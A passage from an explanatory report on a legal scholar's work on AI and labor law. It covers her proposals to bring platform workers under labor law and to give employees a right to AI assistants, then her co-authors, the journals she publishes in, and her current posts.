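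Tomashevski and Filipova's joint book review from the previous year, *Artificial Intelligence, labour and society* (2025), discusses a Brussels collection of the same name. It also favors a human-centered approach to AI at work. Employer liability fits this approach easily. Digital employees could fit only if their status did not reduce what human employees can claim.

### Platform workers and their own AI

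Filipova makes more immediate proposals in a recent solo article for the *Journal of Russian Law*, which concerns the balance between private and public law. An employment contract is a private agreement, but labor law imposes mandatory rules on it because the employee is the weaker side. As AI gives employers more power, legislators will want to add prohibitions and duties to restore the balance between the two sides. If they add too many, she argues, the parties will have nothing left to agree on, and labor law will become a branch of public law.

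To prevent this, she would bring platform workers under labor law, allow more individual terms in employment contracts, and recognize employees' right to use AI assistants. She also wants lawmakers to use new tools AI makes available.

The article marks a change of emphasis from 2020, when she mainly proposed a duty to retrain and limits on monitoring and data analysis. All three were mandatory rules, and she now worries about having too many of those. The positions are compatible, since an employee with a good AI assistant may need fewer protective rules but would still benefit from a limit on brain-wave monitoring.

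The right to an AI assistant could matter a good deal to people who work through online platforms. In their 2026 article, Tomashevski and Filipova note that Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, forbids its workers to use robots, scripts or other automated methods. The platform can therefore use software to manage workers who may not use it to do their work. A right to AI assistants might override such a ban, although a client paying specifically for human judgment could fairly object. An ordinary employer could also object if the assistant sent confidential files to an outside company. To be workable, the right would need exceptions for both cases.

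Bringing platform workers under labor law is the more urgent proposal, and it directly conflicts with the Russian law of 2025. It would help the courier more than any of the definitions of digital employers, because he could challenge the decision to block him without first having to persuade a court that he was an employee.

### Co-authors, journals and present posts

Tomashevski reviewed Filipova's 2021 monograph in the journal *Labor and Social Law* in early 2022, long before they wrote about digital employees. Koroteev and Ildar Begishev are the other co-authors with a clear connection to her work on AI.

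She publishes mostly in Russian law journals. *State and Law* has published her work since 2018, and the law journal of the Higher School of Economics published her 2020 article and her 2025 article with Tomashevski. Her 2022 article on the national AI strategy and its consequences for labor law appeared in the law series of St Petersburg University's journal.

The *Journal of Digital Technologies and Law* published her article with Koroteev, her study of Chinese regulation and a long 2024 article on robots, cyborgs and genetically enhanced people. The journal's publisher is Kazan Innovative University, where Tomashevski and Begishev work. The journal also lists her among scholars from Uzbekistan, next to Robiya Toshboyeva of Tashkent State University of Law. The list is arranged by country and gives each person's post, as a list of editorial board members or reviewers might, but it does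 not state their role at the journal, so it does not establish that she is a board member.

Her most recent dated author note, in the April 2026 *Kutafin Law Review* record, still lists her post in Nizhny Novgorod, and there is no sign that she has since left.

It is unclear whether she still heads CARCAIR. Her author notes from June 2023 and March 2024 mention the center, while those from 2025 and 2026 mention only Nizhny Novgorod. That could mean she has stepped down, but it is weak evidence, because her 2024 article in *State and Law* also lists only Nizhny Novgorod, and she submitted it in October 2023, the same month she opened the center's European project in Samarkand. The journal's list of scholars from Uzbekistan still calls her the center's head, but is undated. No readily available source names a successor or confirms that she held the post in late 2026.
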